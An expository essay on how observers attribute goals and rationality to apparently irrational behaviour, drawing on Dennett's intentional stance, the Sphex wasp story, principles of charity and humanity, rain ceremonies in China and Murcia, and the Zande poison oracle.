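# Attributing Goals and Rationality to Systems Whose Behaviour Looks Irrational

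## How observers attribute goals, and what "irrational" can mean

To attribute a goal is to infer from behaviour what a person, animal, group or machine is trying to bring about. People do this all day without noticing, but it gets hard when the behaviour looks useless or self-defeating. The observer can then call the agent irrational, or look for a different goal, belief or rule of conduct under which the behaviour makes sense. Anthropologists have argued over this choice in explaining rain ceremonies, economists in explaining why people turn down free money, and psychiatrists in explaining delusions. The choice is now also a practical problem for developers of AI systems, who often have to infer a program's goal from a record of what it did.

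A shopkeeper sweeps the pavement in front of his shop every morning, although it is usually already clean. A woman watching from across the road calls this irrational because she thinks he sweeps to get a clean pavement and can see that it is clean, so he is wasting his effort. But she has assumed both his goal and his belief. If his eyesight is poor, he may think the pavement is dirty. If he wants exercise, or wants passers-by to see that somebody looks after the place, a clean pavement gives him no reason to stop. To call an act irrational is to judge how well it fits a goal and a set of beliefs, and the observer has usually assumed both.

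In *Some problems about rationality*, the sociologist Lukes (1967) distinguished five senses in which writers call an action rational. Whether the sweeping counts as rational depends on which sense is used.

| An action is rational if... | The shopkeeper's sweeping |
|---|---|
| it aims at some goal | Rational on almost any account of him |
| it is in fact the most efficient means to a given end | Irrational, if the end is to clean a pavement that is already clean |
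| the agent believes it to be the most efficient means to his end | Depends on what he thinks about the dirt |
| it in fact serves his long-term ends, whether or not he has expressed them | Rational, if a tidy front brings in trade |
| its ends are the ones he ought to have | Depends on one's view of how a man should spend his mornings |

People arguing about irrationality often switch, without acknowledging it, from what works to what the agent thinks will work. A patient who takes a useless medicine on her doctor's advice has made a bad choice judged by its results, but a sensible one given what she believed.

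### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known account of how observers attribute goals to a system. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes a four-step strategy he calls the intentional stance, in which an observer predicts what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent with the beliefs and desires it ought to have.

1. Decide to treat the thing as a rational agent.
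2. Work out which beliefs such an agent should hold, considering where it is and what it is for.
3. Work out in the same way which desires it should have.
4. Predict that it will do whatever best serves those desires if those beliefs are true.

Dennett gives rules for judging what an agent believes, what it wants and how well it reasons. The observer assumes that the agent believes every truth that is relevant to its interests and available from its experience. A false belief needs a special explanation, which will consist mostly of true beliefs. A man who wrongly thinks there is a snake on the barstool, for example, is right that he is in a bar and that he seems to see a snake. For desires, the observer starts with survival, food, comfort, the absence of pain and a few others, then adds whatever the agent believes is a means to these. Wanting comfort or any of the other basic things needs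 no further reason, so explanations of other desires can stop there. A bizarre or harmful desire needs a special explanation, as a false belief does. The observer also assumes at first that the agent reasons perfectly, and lowers that estimate as the facts require.

Dennett calls a person's unforced word the very best evidence of what that person wants, but he warns that putting wants into words pushes people to declare more exact wants than they had. He jokes about a diner who orders baked beans and is asked, "How many?" Once the diner names a number, he has an interest in getting that number, which he didn't have before.

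To explain a puzzling act, an observer reverses the reasoning used in prediction. She assumes the act is rational and asks which beliefs and desires would make it so. The philosopher Datteri (2026), in *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots*, gives an example of how easily this can be done. A robot vacuum cleaner is low on charge, and an observer credits it with the desire to recharge and the belief that its dock is in the kitchen. If it then turns away from the kitchen, she can still treat it as rational by crediting it with the belief that there is a more powerful dock in the dining room. Goals are as easy to add as beliefs, since any behaviour is the best way of reaching some goal. Such an attribution explains nothing until the observer finds independent evidence for it, such as the robot heading for the dining room from other parts of the house too.

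Dennett describes two other stances an observer can use when the intentional stance fails. In the design stance, the observer predicts a system from what its makers built or trained it to do, or from what natural selection shaped it to do. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. In the physical stance, the observer predicts from the system's material state and the laws of physics. This is the only stance left if the clock is filled with liquid helium. According to *The Design Stance and Its Artefacts* (Vermaas, Carrara and colleagues, 2010), the observer gives up the intentional stance when the system does not act rationally, and the design stance when its parts malfunction. The choice is practical and depends on which stance gives accurate predictions for the least work.

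Vermaas and his co-authors also found that Dennett uses "design stance" in two senses, which they propose to treat as separate stances. Sometimes he means only that the parts of a thing serve some purpose, as an old flat iron serves to hold a door open whatever its maker intended. At other times he brings in a designer with intentions, and even writes of "Mother Nature" designing organisms. The distinction matters because a designer's purpose, the purpose a thing now serves and the thing's own goal (if it has one) can all differ.

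Dennett's theory relies on rationality, but he declined to define it. In a passage that Datteri quotes, he writes, "What then do I say rationality is? I don't say". He did say that it is neither logical consistency nor the habit of believing everything that follows from one's beliefs. This is in slight tension with *True Believers*, where the observer starts by assuming both and relaxes them later. Without a definition, two observers can take the same stance towards the same robot, credit it with the same beliefs and desires, and still predict different acts, because they have different ideas of what the rational act would be.

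### The wasp at her burrow

Dennett's favourite example of a creature that only seems to reason is a digger wasp of the genus *Sphex*, which he took from a 1963 book by the engineer Dean Wooldridge. The female paralyses a cricket with her sting and drags it to her burrow as food for her young. She leaves it on the threshold, goes inside, then comes out and pulls it in. From the intentional stance, she wants a safe place to store food and is checking the burrow for trouble. But if an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the threshold and goes in to check again. When he moves it again, she repeats the check, and on one occasion she did so forty times.

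If the wasp were rational, she would pull the cricket straight in after inspecting the burrow. She doesn't, and explaining this by giving her extra beliefs, such as that an intruder slips in each time, soon becomes far-fetched. So the observer falls back on the design stance. Natural selection has given the wasp a routine in which a cricket on the threshold triggers an inspection. Someone who knows the routine can predict all forty repetitions without asking what the wasp wants. Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for such behaviour, and Dennett used the story for some thirty years.

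In *The Sphex story*, the philosopher Keijzer (2013) checked the original sources and found that many of the wasps do not behave like this. The French naturalist Henri Fabre, who published the experiment in 1879, did see one wasp repeat herself forty times. But when he tried another colony of the same species, the wasps dragged the cricket straight in after two or three trials. The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham tested a related wasp over several days, and she broke the routine each time, once after four removals and on the last day after seven visits. A popular science book of 1931, apparently Wooldridge's source, reported Fabre's forty repetitions and the Peckhams' contrary result in the same paragraph. Wooldridge included the forty repetitions but omitted the Peckhams' result. He also left out Fabre's name, which made the story harder to check for readers who knew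 more about computers than about insects.

The most careful test Keijzer found is Jane Brockmann's, from 1985. She moved the prey of 31 wasps to fifteen different spots within eight centimetres of the burrow, in random order. Twelve wasps repeated the visit all fifteen times. Ten broke the loop by pulling the prey in from one of the new spots, five gave up looking for the prey, and four did not finish for other reasons. When she retested fourteen of the wasps, four stayed in the loop and five broke out.

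The repeated visit is also less stupid than it looks. Brockmann thought that prey easily jams in the tunnel if the wasp pulls it in backwards from the wrong position, so it is safer to put it back in place first. Walter Teschner, who studied related wasps in the 1950s, saw that some of them use the trip inside to turn round. The design stance is still the right one to take towards a wasp that repeats herself fifteen times. But the people who retold the story took the failure of one rational explanation as proof that the visit had no purpose, when they had only shown that "checking the larder" was a poor guess at the purpose. Keijzer suspects that the story spread because people very quickly sort things into agents and mere mechanisms, and they immediately stop seeing a wasp as an agent when an experimenter has complete control over it.

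### Charity, humanity and the lemonade stand

Observers are much slower to stop looking for reasons when the behaviour is a person's, and philosophers have tried to say how slow they should be. Neil Wilson, who named the principle of charity in the late 1950s, imagined a man called Charles who makes five statements about "Caesar": that he conquered Gaul, crossed the Rubicon, was murdered on the Ides of March, overused a certain Latin construction, and married Boadicea. Wilson proposed that Charles means whoever makes the largest number of these statements true. That person is Julius Caesar, so Charles is mistaken about the marriage to Boadicea. Willard Van Orman Quine and Donald Davidson extended the idea from names to the interpretation of people in general. In Davidson's version, the one most philosophers now have in mind, an interpreter should assume that others are mostly right and consistent,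 and should prefer the interpretation that brings their beliefs closest to her own, so she should first treat an apparent error as a sign that she has misinterpreted them.

In 1973 Richard Grandy proposed a different rule, the principle of humanity, under which an interpreter should attribute the attitudes she would have in the other person's circumstances, including the errors. Suppose the shopkeeper comes out before sunrise, looks at the shadows of branches under a street lamp and mutters "filthy again". An interpreter trying to maximise agreement would look for something true he might have meant, but one following Grandy would ask what she would have thought in that light and conclude that he mistook the shadows for dirt. Under the principle of humanity she can attribute any number of errors, provided she can see how she would have come to make them, whereas the principle of charity requires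 her to keep them few.

Stephen Stich's objection to Dennett supports the same conclusion. In *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, first published in 1981, Stich (2011) starts from Dennett's claim that when a prediction fails, people first revise their view of what the agent knows or wants, and only later doubt its rationality. Stich thinks this is wrong about everyday life. When a boy at a lemonade stand hands back two cents too little, people assume he is bad at sums. Nobody supposes that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents, and few would suspect him of cheating. An astronaut sends his craft into a spin because he forgot to allow for an asteroid he could see through the window. Smith knows that chocolate will give him a week of painful hives, and eats the bar anyway. People describe such lapses in terms of belief and desire all the time, yet a perfectly rational agent could not commit any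 of them. Stich adds that if only ideal reasoners had beliefs, the psychology of reasoning errors would be incoherent.

Dennett's answers, as Stich collects them, are not quite consistent. In some places he holds that when a person contradicts himself, no coherent description of his beliefs is possible at that point, so the observer must drop to the design stance, as people sometimes do with the insane. He compares building a permitted level of error into the theory of belief to adding a rule to chess that a game with a few illegal moves is still legal. Elsewhere he accepts that people learn from experience where others tend to go wrong, but says they add this knowledge to a framework in which agents believe and want what they should.

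Stich has the stronger argument on the ordinary cases, but part of Dennett's second answer survives. To see the boy's two cents as a subtraction mistake, the customer must already assume that he knows what a quarter is, means to give change, and would hand over the rest if she pointed out the error. She can identify the mistake only because so much else about him makes sense. An appeal to evolution, which Stich also finds in Dennett, helps less. Natural selection favours useful beliefs, which need not be true. An animal that falls ill once after eating something and then avoids every similar food will be wrong about most of those foods, but may live longer as a result.

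Stich proposes that people judge one another by comparison with themselves rather than with an ideal reasoner. He gives the example of two factory employees. Oscar fails to stop a dangerous operation because he did not see what his data implied, which nobody could have seen without a theorem that a mathematician proved six months after the explosion. Otto has memorised the instruction to order an evacuation when the red light flashes, but he sees the light and does nothing, and later says that it never occurred to him. People excuse Oscar but look for a hidden motive in Otto's case, because they cannot imagine failing in that way themselves. Stich's proposal is very close to Grandy's principle, and he admits that such explanation does not extend to the exotic and the insane. An observer who judges others by comparison with herself will find some people irrational partly because they are unlike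 her.

Datteri takes no side between Dennett and Stich. He argues that attributing a mind and attributing rationality are independent, so an observer can do either alone. She can say that a thermostat behaves in the best way for keeping a room at a steady temperature without deciding whether it wants anything. She can also credit the robot vacuum cleaner with beliefs and desires and connect them to its movements by a simple regularity, such as that it turns towards a room whenever it wants to recharge and believes the dock is there. The regularity can even be irrational. If she knows that the robot always draws a certain fallacious inference, she can use that to predict its next belief correctly. Datteri's practical complaint is that researchers who test whether people take the intentional stance towards robots mostly ask about minds. A participant's agreement that a robot "wants" something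 doesn't show whether she expects it to act sensibly on that want.

That seems right, and it makes the observer's original choice less strict. The observer can call an act irrational and still attribute a goal to the agent, because an agent can pursue its goal badly.

### Four readings of one act

For the shopkeeper's sweeping there are four sorts of explanation, and each could be true of some shopkeeper.

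On the literal reading, the agent acts because he believes the act will achieve the goal he states. If a man says he sweeps the pavement to get the dirt off, that is why he sweeps, and if there is no dirt, he is mistaken. This reading is easy to test, because he should stop sweeping once he sees in good light that the pavement is clean.

On the symbolic reading, the act expresses or stands for something, and the agent does not intend it to achieve its apparent end. The shopkeeper's sweeping shows passers-by that a respectable person keeps the shop. He would therefore sweep as readily on clean mornings as on dirty ones, and might not bother on a day when the road was closed and nobody could see him.

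The functional reading is that the act persists because of an effect the agent need not intend or know of. While the shopkeeper sweeps outside, neighbours stop to talk, and people who have talked to him buy from him. Owners who stay indoors lose trade and close, so the sweepers remain. (The sociologist Robert Merton called such an effect a latent function if it helps a group persist and its members neither intend nor recognise it.) The causal claim is nearly always the weak point. Every act has effects, some of them welcome, so an observer who finds a useful effect still has to show how it keeps the act going. In this example, sweeping persists because the shops whose owners stay indoors close.

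On the policy reading, the act is wasteful by itself but follows a rule that is beneficial over many occasions. The shopkeeper sweeps at seven without checking the pavement, because checking it and deciding whether to sweep every morning would be more trouble than sweeping. He can admit that sweeping on Tuesday was a waste and still be right to sweep on Wednesday. An animal that avoids every food resembling the one that made it ill also benefits from following a rule, though we needn't assume it chose the rule. This reading is easy to abuse, because an ingenious observer can invent a beneficial rule for almost any wasteful act. The observer needs evidence that the shopkeeper follows the proposed rule and that the rule is beneficial.

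The readings can overlap. A shopkeeper may sweep both to remove dirt and to look respectable, and also attract customers without knowing it. An observer should not infer a reason from an effect. A function is an effect of an act that helps explain why the act continues, whereas a motive is a reason the agent has. The wasp's visit may be useful because it lets her turn round underground, but that doesn't show what she has in mind. There is more evidence about the shopkeeper's motives, because his understanding of what he is doing shows in what he says and how he adjusts his behaviour. Suppose the neighbours start to pass at nine instead of seven. If he sweeps in order to meet them, he will start sweeping at nine, but if meeting them was only an effect, he will keep sweeping at seven and lose customers without knowing why.

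## Rain ceremonies: symbol, social function or attempt to make rain

When the Herero of Namibia want rain, a subordinate chief brings a black ox to the paramount chief at sunrise and begs for rain. The paramount chief sprinkles the ox with water, and the people let it wander off so that the rain will wander about the country in the same way. They may repeat this for several days before killing and eating the ox. In tenth-century China, a magistrate called Li prayed to a clay dragon for rain and caned it when no rain came. Espín-Sánchez, Gil-Guirado and Ryan (2023) retell both stories in *Praying for Rain*. They found clear evidence of a rain ritual in 39% of the 1,208 ethnic groups they could check, and the written record of such rites covers fourteen centuries in Spain and twenty-two in China.

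Rain ceremonies have no effect on the weather, and the people who held them could see that rain often failed to come. An observer has to explain why they continued for centuries with something that did not work, or show that they were trying to do something other than make rain.

The anthropologist James Frazer interpreted rain ceremonies as literal attempts to make rain in *The Golden Bough*, first published in 1890. He thought that magicians, like scientists, assume that events follow fixed laws, but that magicians have the laws wrong. One of their supposed laws is that like produces like, so they believe a chief can bring rain by sprinkling water on an ox. Frazer explained that nobody noticed the mistake because rain always falls sooner or later after a ceremony, which makes the ceremony seem to work.

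The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who began writing notes on Frazer's book in 1931, found this hard to believe. He asked why people had not noticed that it always rains eventually, even without a ceremony. He thought Frazer had made whole peoples look stupid, and that stupidity was not a plausible explanation for so much of human life. His best-known argument concerns an African "rain-king" whom people ask for rain when the rainy season is due. Wittgenstein took the timing to show that they do not really think the king can make rain, because if they did, they would go to him in the dry months, when the land is a desert. He compared them with people who hold a ceremony just before sunrise but simply light lamps at night.

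The fact that people hold rain ceremonies when rain is due is weaker evidence than it seems that they don't expect the ceremonies to make rain. Frazer reports that when a rain-king of the upper Nile failed to bring rain, his people demanded it, and if the sky stayed clear they cut open his belly, where they believed he kept the storms. Frazer relied on travellers' reports, which may be inaccurate, but people who thought the king merely led a celebration of the season would have had no reason to blame him for the weather. A person can also believe that a method works only at certain times, just as a farmer who sows in spring and never in midwinter still believes that sowing produces crops.

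In 2009 the sociologist Mark Chaves opened a presidential address to the Society for the Scientific Study of Religion with an anecdote that has the same moral. A rainmaker, asked to perform his ceremony in the dry season, replied that only a fool would do that. Chaves took the story from the anthropologist Stanley Tambiah, who attributed it to the ethnographer Meyer Fortes. Hong and Henrich, in *Instrumentality, Empiricism, and Rationality in Nuosu Divination*, think it very likely that Chaves and Tambiah misinterpreted Fortes, but they say so in a footnote that does not explain how. Even if the rainmaker did give this answer, he may have meant that his ceremony, like sowing, has to be done in the right season.

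### Expressing a wish

The anthropologist John Beattie defended the symbolic reading in the 1960s. He argued that magic acts out a wish in symbols, so an observer should interpret it more as she would interpret a play than as she would test a scientific hypothesis. Hong and Henrich, who reject this approach, illustrate it with people who chant while they sow. On the symbolic reading, the chanters know that chanting does not make seeds grow, and they chant because sowing matters to the whole community and deserves a ceremony. The Herero, similarly, would sprinkle the ox to express how badly they want rain. (The anthropologist Robin Horton later revived Frazer's comparison of magic with science, while the philosopher Peter Winch drew on Wittgenstein to oppose it.)

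Scholars disagree about whether Wittgenstein himself held an expressive theory. In one note he says that when he is furious he sometimes beats the ground or a tree with his walking stick, although he does not believe that the ground is to blame or that beating it will help. He adds that all rites are of this kind. The philosopher Peter Hacker reads such remarks, at least in part, as saying that rites express wishes and other attitudes. Brian Clack thinks that Wittgenstein traced rites to instinct. Dromm, in *Wittgenstein on Frazer and Explanation*, rejects both interpretations because Wittgenstein also wrote that the very idea of wanting to explain a practice seemed wrong to him, and tracing rites to emotion or instinct is still a way of explaining them, as Frazer's theory was. According to Dromm, Wittgenstein mentions the walking stick to make rites seem less strange. A reader who has felt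 the same impulse can imagine taking part in one, whether or not rites actually began this way.

Dromm's interpretation makes better sense of Wittgenstein's hostility to explanation. It fits the rain-king argument less well, because there Wittgenstein infers what a particular people believe from when they act. Evidence about those people could show that he was wrong. Observers who recognise an impulse of their own in a rite still need such evidence, because they can easily imagine a motive that the participants do not have.

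### Merton and the Hopi

*Manifest and Latent Functions* (Merton, 1957) discusses the ceremonies that the Hopi of Arizona hold to bring abundant rain. Robert Merton, the sociologist who named latent functions, thought that calling these ceremonies superstitious, as observers often do, was mere name-calling, because it does not explain why the Hopi keep them up. He left the question of whether they produce rain to meteorologists and thought sociologists should look at their consequences for the group. Following the French sociologist Émile Durkheim, he suggested that such ceremonies strengthen the group's identity by regularly bringing its scattered members together for a common activity.

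He used this example to distinguish manifest functions, which the participants intend, from latent functions, which they neither intend nor recognise. Bringing rain would be the manifest function of the Hopi ceremonies if they brought any, and strengthening the group is their latent function.

By this definition, the latent function cannot be a dancer's reason for dancing, because people who do not recognise that a ceremony unites them cannot attend it for that purpose. Merton takes the literal reading, that the ceremonies are designed to produce rain, but then sets this purpose aside to study their effects. He therefore never explains why the participants perform the rite, or why they go on believing in it, if they do. He also offers no evidence that the ceremonies hold the Hopi together or that the Hopi would otherwise have dropped them, and says only that observers may find such functions.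 Merton noticed that sociologists look for latent functions mainly when they already know that a practice cannot achieve its stated purpose. This habit is hard to justify, because a dance that did bring rain would unite the dancers just as well.

The Chinese scholar Xunzi gave a social account of rain sacrifices in the third century BCE. If people sacrifice and it rains, he wrote, this means nothing, because it would have rained anyway. He thought an educated man should value the sacrifice as a cultural practice, even though common people believed it had supernatural power. A reader who accepted this account knew about the social benefits and could take part for their sake, so those benefits were no longer latent. But Xunzi was arguing against what most of his contemporaries believed, and Chinese governments went on trying to make rain for another two thousand years.

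### What Chinese officials did in a drought

People who hold a ceremony only to express a wish have no particular reason to replace it when no rain comes, but people trying to make rain should prefer ceremonies that seem to work and try something else after a failure. In *Magic and Empiricism in Early Chinese Rainmaking*, Hong, Slingerland and Henrich (2024) looked for signs of this behaviour in China's long written record and concluded that rainmaking was an attempt to make rain. Hong's doctoral dissertation, *The Evolution of Ineffective Technologies in Human Societies* (2022), gives a fuller account of the evidence.

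The instructions that officials followed resemble a repair manual, with another step to try if one fails. According to the official history of the Sui dynasty, which ruled around the year 600, if a drought comes after the fourth month, the government should pray and make seven improvements to its policies, such as fairer criminal justice and lower taxes. Local officials should bathe, fast for three days and pray. If there is no rain after seven days, they should start again, and if the whole procedure fails, they should turn to the local deities who often bring clouds. The procedure in a popular handbook, *The Divine Farmer's Book of Praying for Rain*, begins with a dance. If that fails, the town closes its southern gate and puts water outside. The next step is to expose shamans to the sun, and the last is to burn a pile of firewood on the sacred mountain.

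Officials also improvised. In the drought of 1078 the essayist Zeng Gong, then governor of Fuzhou, tried five methods in twenty days. In 1004 the emperor Zhenzong, who had a Confucian education, had a foreign monk summon rain with images of dragons. He remarked afterwards that the method was unconventional but that one should not avoid it if it saved people from drought. The first Ming emperor gave a local deity three days to produce rain and threatened to ruin its shrine if it did not.

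Some of these officials checked results with care. Before the Song dynasty government (960 to 1279) granted titles to local deities for answering prayers, the county magistrate sent people to find out whether the reported miracles had taken place. The final report sometimes named the witnesses. One rainmaking method used lizards, because they look like dragons. An administrator recommended it to the emperor because he had used it successfully himself. After an official trial appeared to work, the government promoted the method so widely that people ran short of lizards and used geckos. In the eighth century, the emperor Daizong told the monk Amoghavajra that he would get credit for rain within three days, but not for later rain. Daizong had evidently noticed that rain comes sooner or later anyway, which Wittgenstein thought any believer in rainmaking must have missed.

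Educated men wrote these records, which are therefore better evidence about officials than about the farmers who watched. An official had reasons to be seen doing something in a drought, whatever he believed. But a governor who wanted only to look concerned could have repeated one impressive ceremony, and an emperor who did not believe in rainmaking is unlikely to have set a three-day limit or checked the miracles of village gods.

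People watched the results this closely and still did not find out that nothing worked. Hong attributes this partly to the large number of methods they were comparing. Suppose there are 100 useless methods, people try each of them ten times, and the chance of rain after any one attempt is 30%. The expected number of methods that succeed exactly *k* times is 100 × C(10, *k*) × 0.3^*k* × 0.7^(10−*k*), where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts out of ten. The average method will succeed three times, but about ten will succeed five times, about four will succeed six times, and one will probably succeed seven times. Officials who drop the failures and recommend the best performers to the next county are behaving sensibly, but the methods they recommend did better only by luck.

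Selective reporting made the record look even better. Hong searched the official dynastic histories for prayers to start or stop rain or snow. For the Song dynasty he found 179 attempts, of which the historians recorded 37 as successes and 2 as failures, with no outcome given for the other 140. For the Qing, the last dynasty, he found 146 attempts, with 54 recorded successes and 2 failures. Hong suspects that many of the missing outcomes were failures. He cannot show this directly, but the delays recorded in the Qing history support him. The weather changed on the day of the rite in 42% of the successes, but in others it took up to thirty days, and historians who allowed that long would seldom have had to record a failure.

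A few Chinese writers understood the problem. In the twelfth century, Lü Zuqian discussed an ancient chronicle full of accurate divinations. He pointed out that people must have made tens of thousands of divinations in the 222 years it covers, and that the chronicler had kept a few dozen that came true.

Doing nothing would have worked as well as any ceremony, but it could not build up a similar reputation, because nobody records that a county held no ceremony in a drought and then had rain. Failed ceremonies had little to do with why educated Chinese turned against rainmaking in the early twentieth century. In the drought of 1934, philanthropists and businessmen in Shanghai invited a Daoist dignitary, the "Heaven's Master" Zhang, to perform a rain ritual. It rained afterwards, and Western-educated writers made fun of him. Hong looked at 66 articles from that year that mentioned praying for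 rain. Of these, 44% were openly hostile, and nine in ten of the hostile articles mentioned no failed ceremony. Their writers had learned that rain comes from condensing water vapour, and on that theory rain after a ceremony is no evidence that the ceremony worked, however often it happens.

### Why a late prayer persuades

Luck and selective reporting could make a rain ceremony look effective in any climate. Espín-Sánchez and colleagues propose another cause, which depends on the local pattern of rain. They use the *hazard* of rain, the chance of rain today given the number of days since it last rained. In some places, such as the Ainu lands in northern Japan, the hazard stays about the same however long a dry spell lasts. Around Seattle, the hazard falls as the dry spell continues. In the Spanish city of Murcia, where the Catholic church has prayed for rain since at least the fourteenth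 century, it falls for about two months and then rises to roughly double its lowest level.

In their model, a religious leader starts praying a certain number of days after the last rain and continues until it rains. The people know from long experience how often it rains when he is praying (*h*₁) and when he is not (*h*₀). They assume that without prayer the chance of rain would always be *h*₀, however long the drought. Before looking at the evidence, they believe God listens with probability *p*, which is below one half. If he does, the chance of rain during prayer is *ω*. They therefore expect rain during prayer at a rate of *pω* + (1 − *p*)*h*₀, and they support the leader only if *h*₁ is at least that high.

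Suppose that prayer has no effect on rain, and that the chance of rain is 10% in each of the first two weeks of a dry spell, 20% in each of the next two, and 40% in every week after that. A priest can start praying in the third week or wait until the fifth.

| Prayer starts in | Dry spells that last until prayer | Chance of rain in a week without prayer | Chance of rain in a week with prayer |
|---|---|---|---|
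| Week 3 | 81% | 10% | 29% |
| Week 5 | 52% | 14% | 40% |

A sceptic might think there is a 40% chance that God listens, and that if he does, the weekly chance of rain will be 60%. If the priest starts in the third week, she expects rain in 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 10% = 30% of the weeks with prayer. She sees it in 29%, so she remains narrowly unconvinced. If the priest waits until the fifth week, she expects about 33% and sees 40%, so she supports him. Waiting makes the prayers more convincing but gives the priest fewer chances to impress anyone, because nearly half of all dry spells end before he starts. If the chance of rain were 20% in every week, she would see rain in 20% of weeks with or without prayer, whenever he began, and he could never persuade her.

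The sceptic wrongly assumes that rain would have stayed as unlikely as it was early in the dry spell. To correct this mistake, she would need to see long droughts in which nobody prayed, and the custom ensures that there are none. This is an answer to Wittgenstein's question about why people do not notice that it rains anyway. In a dry spell, they can see rain come without prayer only early on.

The priest does not need to know any of this either. In the model, each new leader gets a random starting time and replaces the old leader if his prayers win more support. Over generations, the prayers in the surviving customs become well timed, although nobody has worked out the timing.

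The church in Murcia acted as if results mattered. In January 1782 the town council asked it to pray because the drought was harming crops and public health. The church took a collection, then held three days of masses for the souls in purgatory. When no rain came, it held a procession and seven masses dedicated to the Virgen de la Fuensanta, a local image of the Virgin Mary. The council recorded a notable rainfall on 13 February, and nine days later the church gave thanks to the same image. New images often replaced those that had failed to bring rain.

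Espín-Sánchez and colleagues tested whether prayers predicted rain by comparing the church's daily records from 1600 to 1836 with the minutes of the town council, which noted heavy rain independently. The council recorded notable rainfall on 0.203% of days. If the church had prayed in the previous thirty days, the chance was 0.144 percentage points higher (standard error 0.057) after allowing for the month of the year, an increase of 71% relative to the average. Prayers predicted the church's own thanksgiving services for rain more strongly, with an increase of 0.787 percentage points on an average of 0.254%. But this result is less reliable, because the church may have been more willing to give thanks for rain that followed its own prayers.

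The council recorded fewer than one such rainfall a year on average. The study therefore shows that prayers were well timed, but not how often ordinary residents of Murcia saw a prayer followed by a shower, or what they concluded when they did.

The three researchers matched each ethnic group in the worldwide comparison to the nearest modern weather station. About 30% of the groups whose hazard does not rise late in a dry spell had a rain ritual. The share was 14 percentage points higher (standard error 3.7) among groups whose hazard does rise. After accounting for the shape of the hazard, the researchers found that groups in drier or more variable climates were no more likely to pray for rain. Groups that depended on farming were 11 points more likely to do so than others. The researchers conclude that people adopt rainmaking where they need rain and where prayer can look effective, as the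 literal reading predicts.

The worldwide result has some weaknesses. The researchers counted a group as having no rain ritual if they found no clear record of one, so some of the differences may reflect what ethnographers recorded. A defender of the symbolic reading could also argue that places where a long dry season gives way to a rainy one would often have both a hazard that rises late in a dry spell and ceremonies that celebrate the change of season. This objection has less force in Murcia. A ceremony that marked the season would have followed the calendar more closely, but the number of prayers there ranged from none in some years to ten in others, and prayers predicted rain even within a given month.

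The model also implies that we should expect believers to pray when rain is likely, because a custom of praying when rain is unlikely would fail so often that few people would come to believe in it. Wittgenstein drew the opposite conclusion about the rain-king, arguing that people who pray when the rains are due cannot believe that prayer brings rain. The participants may be trying to make rain, as the literal reading holds, while a functional reading explains when they pray. The late start persists because it makes prayers look successful, an effect that nobody involved has to intend or understand. In Murcia and under the Sui, people prayed because they were in a drought, which is fairly close to what Wittgenstein said real believers would do.

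### Rites with more than one purpose

The symbolists' best reply is that a rite can be both an expression and an attempt to get something done. Beattie accepted that people who perform magic usually hope for a result. When the people of Murcia gave thanks for rain that had already fallen, they were expressing gratitude, even if some of them also thought it wise to stay on good terms with the Virgin. The ox feast may matter to the Herero who eat it whether or not it rains. Evidence that people were trying to make rain is compatible with all of this, but it rules out the stronger claim that they were not trying to, at least for the Chinese officials and Spanish clergy whose conduct is on record.

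On an intermediate view, magic is "quasi-instrumental", meaning that people perform it for a result but nobody can know, even in principle, how the actions produce it. Hong, in *The ritual stance does not apply to magic in general*, replies that practitioners often think they know exactly how. The Han scholar Dong Zhongshu, for example, taught that rain belongs to *yin*, the moist and female principle, and that things of the same kind attract each other. He therefore advised towns in a drought to close their southern gates, open the northern ones, keep the men indoors and have the women go out in public. In Dong's theory, closing the gates helped to cause rain, though an observer might take it for a symbol of the wish for rain.

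Hong also argues that the social benefits of a rain rite depend on belief in its power. A magistrate who prays to calm a hungry county will succeed only if the people expect his prayers to work. This seems right for a real drought with no other remedy, but rites can continue after belief in them fades. In Taiwan, public officials still attend some prayers for rain, though Hong cites surveys in which only a minority expect them to work. Murcia held a large procession with four sacred images in March 2022, and two weeks of heavy rain began some days later. One person there may have been asking for rain while her neighbour was keeping up a town custom. If no rain had followed, the neighbour could still have been satisfied, but the person asking for rain would have had a reason to try another image.

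## The Zande poison oracle: judging a practice by its own standards

The Azande (singular and adjective "Zande") live around the watershed between the Nile and the Congo, and in the 1920s they settled most of their important questions by giving poison to a chicken. The anthropologist Edward Evans-Pritchard, who did fieldwork among them at the time, described the practice in *Witchcraft, Oracles and Magic among the Azande* (1937). Chinese officials could try a different rain ceremony when one failed, but the Azande had no higher authority than the poison oracle, so when it went wrong they explained the failure and consulted it again. Philosophers have argued since the 1960s about whether outsiders may call this irrational or can fairly judge it only by the Azande's own standards.

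### Putting a question to the poison

The oracle's main use was to investigate witchcraft, which the Azande regarded as an everyday nuisance. They thought that some people inherit a substance in the belly that harms others without any spell or medicine. They explained events by witchcraft as well as ordinary causes. When a granary collapsed, they knew that termites had gnawed through its supports, but witchcraft explained, for them, why it fell just when certain people were sitting under it. According to Dennis and Rooke, in *Zande magic and the Dawkins delusion*, however, Azande blamed avoidable mistakes in farming or hunting on incompetence, and nobody could plead witchcraft in defence of lying or adultery.

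The Pitt Rivers Museum's *Consulting the Zande benge oracle*, a record of one of Evans-Pritchard's photographs, shows an operator named Bandutua sitting on the ground, holding a fowl by the beak and pouring in the poison, which the Azande call *benge*. The questioner sits nearby and speaks to the poison. People held consultations away from their houses, often at the edge of the fields, for secrecy and to keep witchcraft from interfering.

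The questioner asks a yes-or-no question and states beforehand which answer the fowl's death will mean. He then checks the result on a second fowl with the outcomes reversed. The philosopher Peter Winch, in *Para comprender a una sociedad primitiva* (the Spanish translation of his 1964 essay *Understanding a Primitive Society*), repeats an example from Evans-Pritchard's book. A man asks whether Prince Ndoruma has put bad medicine in the roof of his hut. The first fowl dies, which means yes. The man then asks whether the oracle told the truth about Ndoruma, and a second fowl must survive to confirm the answer. If both fowls die or both survive, there is no verdict.

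The second test is a real safeguard, because a batch strong enough to kill every fowl, or too weak to kill any, can never produce a verdict. It also prevents the poison's strength from favouring either answer. Suppose the poison kills any fowl with probability *q*, whatever the question. For a confirmed yes, the first fowl must die and the second survive, which has probability *q*(1 − *q*). For a confirmed no, the first must survive and the second die, which has the same probability, (1 − *q*)*q*. If the poison kills 80% of fowls, 16% of consultations will end in a yes, 16% in a no, and 68% without a verdict. But the test cannot show that the fowls' deaths have nothing to do with the question, and half of the confirmed verdicts will go against Ndoruma whether or not he has been near the hut.

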